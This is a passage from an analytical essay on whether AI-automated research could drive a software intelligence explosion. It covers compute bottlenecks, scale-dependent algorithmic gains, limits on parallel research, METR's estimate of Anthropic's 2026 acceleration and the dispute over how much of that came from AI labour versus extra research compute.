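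A reader of Josephson's post also pointed out that researchers first found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in tiny experiments. Each took around 10^19 operations, about seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run in 2025. Barnett gives a similar figure, 4 × 10^19, for all the models in the original transformer paper. Sanderson and colleagues themselves write that small experiments may first reveal a compute-dependent idea. The history therefore shows that the best ideas bring the largest gains at scale, but not that finding them takes a large run.

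Josephson's reply to Davidson brings the two positions even closer. He argues that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to identify promising ideas without constant frontier runs. The remaining dispute is over how far such experiments can shrink.

### Progress that came from scaling up

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how gains change with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs (the leading language architecture before the transformer) with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer had a gain of 7.9 at a low level of performance and 29 at a higher one.

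A new method's compute-equivalent gain can grow with compute, without any further new ideas. Suppose a model's error, above an unavoidable minimum, falls as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−β) under the new one, where C is training compute. Setting the errors equal gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − α/β). If α/β is 0.8, the gain grows tenfold when compute grows 100,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to about 10^22 operations and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. That amount of compute matches the trend for notable models in 2023, though the top models used more. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training text, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The exact figures are uncertain because the extrapolation covers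 about five orders of magnitude of compute, but the two changes would still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference between the slopes were off by a quarter.

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argued that models of an intelligence explosion credit research effort with gains that came partly from larger training runs. Even a company that could run unlimited experiments would lose those gains if its training runs stopped growing. In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used an earlier version of the Gundlach study to estimate the loss. With training compute held fixed, the time for algorithmic efficiency to double rose from about 7 months to 13, and most of the remaining progress came from a single change, the switch to the transformer.

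Halving the rate of progress also halves the estimated returns to research, r. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that this could "very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion. Ho's other correction raises r, because he now thinks software improves about tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, r for OpenAI would be about 2. The halving brings it back to 1, and the correction for fixed chips lowers it to about 0.33. These estimates are rough because the halving applies to the initial training on text, while Ho's tenfold figure also includes later training.

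Past discoveries may also be a poor guide to which algorithms remain to be found. Forethought's notes suggest that larger models could make new kinds of improvement possible, so an intelligence explosion that began with much more compute than we have today might find more of them.

### What small runs can predict

A researcher who tests an idea at one small size can easily reject a good one. Sparse attention looked like a clear failure at 50 million parameters and nearly broke even at 110 million. Testing at several small sizes and fitting a curve would reveal the trend. Gundlach and colleagues used this method to detect the transformer's steeper slope in models of under 30 million parameters, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of its compute.

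Curves fitted to small experiments can also mislead. The rule that Chinchilla scaling replaced came from smaller experiments, and companies that followed it would have made their models too large for the amount of training text. Later work attributed the error partly to the small sizes, but also to an incomplete count of parameters and a badly chosen training schedule. More careful researchers could have fixed the last two problems on the same chips. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Better thinking can reduce the number of large tests a company needs, but nobody has measured by how much.

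Improvements in training data may be easier to test with little compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a gain of 12 and better methods a gain of 3.7, and the two gains were mostly independent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told them that automated researchers could find many such improvements simply by trying them. That would support Davidson's case, although each trial still uses some compute. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text.

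### Limits on working in parallel

Even with enough chips for every experiment, timing would still be a problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published in July 2026, Epoch AI's head of economics argues that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at once (Trammell, 2026). Some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. A training run is a long sequence of calculations, and its results shape the next experiment. Researchers must also divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they learn.

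Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology. It includes tools such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI systems on one project. In his model, effective research input is whichever is smaller: the research effort available, or the amount that current parallelisation technology can use. He distinguishes three cases once AI has automated research:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual models hold and the limit changes nothing.
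- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make progress accelerate indefinitely.

This limit differs from a compute bottleneck because buying more chips does not remove it. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they do not shorten any single experiment. Faster chips would shorten experiments, as would better ways of dividing the work. Researchers can therefore raise the limit with the chips they already have by improving their tools.

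Davidson had doubted a similar limit when replying to readers, because no field of science has reached a point where more research effort was useless. Trammell agrees that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. But automation could multiply researchers far faster than any field has experienced. He expects a large one-time rise in the limit because AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. To find the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

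### Davidson's forecast

Davidson concluded in his Forethought note that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He estimated a 10 to 40% chance of software improving by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware.

A roughly 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year would equal about ten years of progress at the normal rate if that rate is threefold a year, or five years if it is tenfold. Companies would therefore have to average five to ten times today's speed, and more as ideas got harder to find. The 5.7-fold ceiling on the speed-up at ρ = −0.4 almost rules this out. At ρ = −0.2, a tenfold speed-up is possible but requires about a thousand times today's labour, compared with a hundred times under Cobb–Douglas.

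Davidson was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch AI about the likely outcome. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, later put the chance of five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range.

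## How much of the 2026 acceleration came from AI labour and how much from compute

Davidson and Ho forecast what would happen once AI did all the research. By autumn 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at Anthropic for METR to look for a speed-up there. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

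METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### The measured speed-up

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny gives the figures below for growth since October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same range and the same figure for all developers.

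| Estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier results were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic document put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

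METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be decisive.

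The acceleration could also have come from the introduction of reasoning models, without any AI labour. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when the company introduced them in 2024, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models similarly doubled in late 2025, and the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asks why this should not be the same one-off gain arriving later. That would help explain why the speed-up looks smaller when other developers' models are included. METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It credits AI mainly with keeping progress fast since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view too.

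### How much extra labour a doubling takes

If AI did cause most of the speed-up, it must have more than doubled research labour, unless research compute rose as well. Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about an earlier Anthropic model:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

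This is a Cobb–Douglas function with slightly more weight on labour. A fourfold rise in labour here means every employee does everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings, which would help more than hiring four times as many people.

If research compute stays fixed, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so doubling both also doubles the rate.

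Greenblatt calculates that four times the labour would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55), but overall AI progress only 1.75 times as fast, because he attributes a third of overall progress to larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up. METR's benchmark index measures overall progress. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. That takes about 5.3 times the labour if research compute does not change, or 2.5 times as much of both labour and research compute.

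These answers depend heavily on the exponents, and Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace of overall progress without extra research compute takes 3.7 times the labour at 0.7, and 21 times at 0.3. He thought at the time that AI was making Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast. By his formula, that would speed up overall progress by less than 20%, much less than METR later found.

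Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made a similar calculation after METR's assessment came out. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. With equal exponents, she estimated that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace for several months might take about ten times the labour. Her calculation assumes that research compute did not grow faster than before. In informal reports, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

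### Compute that Anthropic bought because of AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. When researchers become more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable to the company. If AI makes researchers u times as productive and extra chips cost the same as the existing ones, the company does best to multiply its research compute by u as well. By Greenblatt's formula, progress then speeds up by u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that gain and compute 45%.

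Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. That attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, AI labour's share would be 24% or 56%. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's spending gives labour a weight of about one third, which would make AI labour's share roughly a quarter.

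METR's interviews suggest that at least some of the extra labour went into running more experiments. One researcher said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Another credited "claudification" with letting them try many more experiments at once. A researcher also reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". These comments fit Tadepalli's account, but we can't tell from them how much compute Anthropic added, since researchers can also run more experiments by making each one smaller.

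METR's findings on compute are compatible with Tadepalli's argument. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that faster growth in research compute still could have. METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, though it was not confident in this forecast. Tadepalli takes the forecast to mean that Anthropic can add more compute, in which case it is not evidence that researchers could manage without the extra chips. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

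The weak point in Tadepalli's case is that he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Nobody has published figures for the company's research compute over the period. To match a 2.5-fold rise in labour, Anthropic would have needed 2.5 times the research compute it would otherwise have had. It probably could not have freed that much by cutting back its final training runs. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took less than a tenth of R&D compute spending, so moving all of that spending to other research would have increased the compute available there by at most about 11%. Most of Anthropic's increase would have had to come from new chips or from chips that were serving customers.

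### Four ways to restore AI's share

Tadepalli considers several reasons why compute might deserve less credit, the most serious being that chips may get more expensive as the company buys more of them. If the cost of an additional chip is proportional to K^η, where K is research compute, the company stops buying when another chip costs as much as it is worth. This happens when compute has risen by a factor of u^(0.55/(0.55 + η)). AI's share of the combined gain from labour and compute is then (0.55 + η)/(1 + η). This share is 55% with constant costs (η = 0) and reaches 80% when η is 1.25, at which each doubling of compute makes an additional chip about 2.4 times as expensive. Barlark reports Tadepalli's figure as about 2.5.

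Alternatively, Anthropic may not have been able to move its chips quickly enough. By the same formula, AI's share of the combined gain reaches 80% only if the company made less than a third of the best adjustment, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading laboratories did not constantly rethink how they allocate compute. That is a reasonable view of their priorities, but it does not show that they could get the chips.

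In both tests, the 80% is a share of the combined gain from labour and compute. METR attributed a fifth of the acceleration to other causes, so AI labour would account for 64% of the total. AI labour could account for all of METR's 80% only if research compute had not responded at all.

If labour and compute are complements, a company with plenty of labour has more reason to buy chips, even at a high price. Barlark reports that AI's share then stays below 75% even if each doubling makes additional chips four times as expensive. This result depends on how strongly the two complement each other. For small changes, a 75% share at that price corresponds to a σ of about 0.4. At the manufacturing value of 0.7, AI's share would be about 81%.

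METR's figure could be nearly right if labour mattered far more than compute, with a weight of about 90% for labour and 10% for compute. Tadepalli finds this implausible because AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff. If they divide their budgets sensibly, labour's weight should be below 55%.

### Whether this compute counts as AI's contribution

METR and Tadepalli may both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so the whole 80% is an effect of AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted it this way. The 44% is the part that would remain if AI had made the researchers more productive but Anthropic had been unable to add chips.

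The larger share is more useful for forecasting Anthropic's progress next year, as long as the company can keep buying chips. A software intelligence explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips, so the smaller share applies there. If the overall speed-up is twofold, 44% of it on a logarithmic scale is a speed-up of about 1.36 times. The smaller share also matters for regulation, because it implies that a cap on research compute would slow AI progress even if AI researchers were very productive.

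The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra reports that the policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A company that bought chips because of AI could argue either way about whether AI automation caused its acceleration.

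### What the speed-up reveals about substitution

Neither the doubling nor Tadepalli's split provides an estimate of σ. If labour and compute both rise 2.5-fold, the CES formula gives 2.5 times the research effort for any σ, even σ = 0, where extra labour alone adds nothing. Tadepalli takes his 55% and 45% from exponents that Greenblatt chose, and Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ is 1.

If Anthropic's research compute stayed on its old trend, the speed-up is more informative about compute bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. In a less cautious version posted six days earlier, he wrote that the result "rules out" strong bottleneck views. Neither version presents the speed-up as evidence against a ceiling on progress several times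 higher than today's pace, which he considers more plausible.

The labour needed for a doubling could in principle narrow the range. With equal weights and unchanged research compute, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour under Cobb–Douglas and about 11 times at ρ = −0.4. The staff's estimate of 12 times is closer to the second figure. But people are poor judges of their own speed-up, and Cotra's point about using up easy ideas could explain why the estimate is above 6.25 without a low σ.

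Davidson also notes that anyone who doubts AI's role needs another explanation for the faster progress. Unless hiring or growth in experiment compute sped up significantly, research effort must have become more productive. That would raise the estimated returns to research, r, and make an explosion more likely for a different reason.

### Why steady growth in compute does not cause an explosion

Analyses of a software intelligence explosion assume a fixed stock of chips, but AI companies keep adding more. Steady growth in compute makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely, so it is not a good reason to conclude, as some people do, that an explosion is more likely in reality than in those analyses.

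Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. An explosion requires that sum to keep rising. If physical compute grows by a constant percentage each year, any continuing acceleration has to come from algorithms.

A natural objection is that more chips also run more experiments and more AI researchers, which speeds up the algorithms themselves. The Cobb–Douglas model can include this effect. Let research and inference compute both grow at a rate g_K, and let AI do all the research, so that labour grows at g_K plus the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A. If labour's weight is 1 − γ, research effort grows at g_K + (1 − γ)g_A. Algorithms grow r times as fast as research effort when progress is steady, which gives

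g_A = r × g_K / [1 − (1 − γ)r]

Ho and Whitfill found roughly r = 1, a labour weight of one third and compute growing 3.7-fold a year for OpenAI. With these values, growth in algorithmic efficiency settles at a constant rate of about sevenfold a year, compared with threefold in their data. If labour and compute are complements, growth eventually settles at only 3.7-fold a year, the growth rate of compute.

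The formula stops working when (1 − γ)r reaches 1, because the feedback from AI researchers is then strong enough to keep progress accelerating. If the labour weight (1 − γ) is one third, r would have to reach 3, however fast the stock of chips was growing. Below that threshold, progress slows if the company stops adding chips and continues at a steady rate if compute keeps growing.

Compute could contribute to an explosion only if its growth kept accelerating, for example because AI designed better chips and built factories faster. That feedback loop involves physical production, so it would be much slower than one that runs on software alone.
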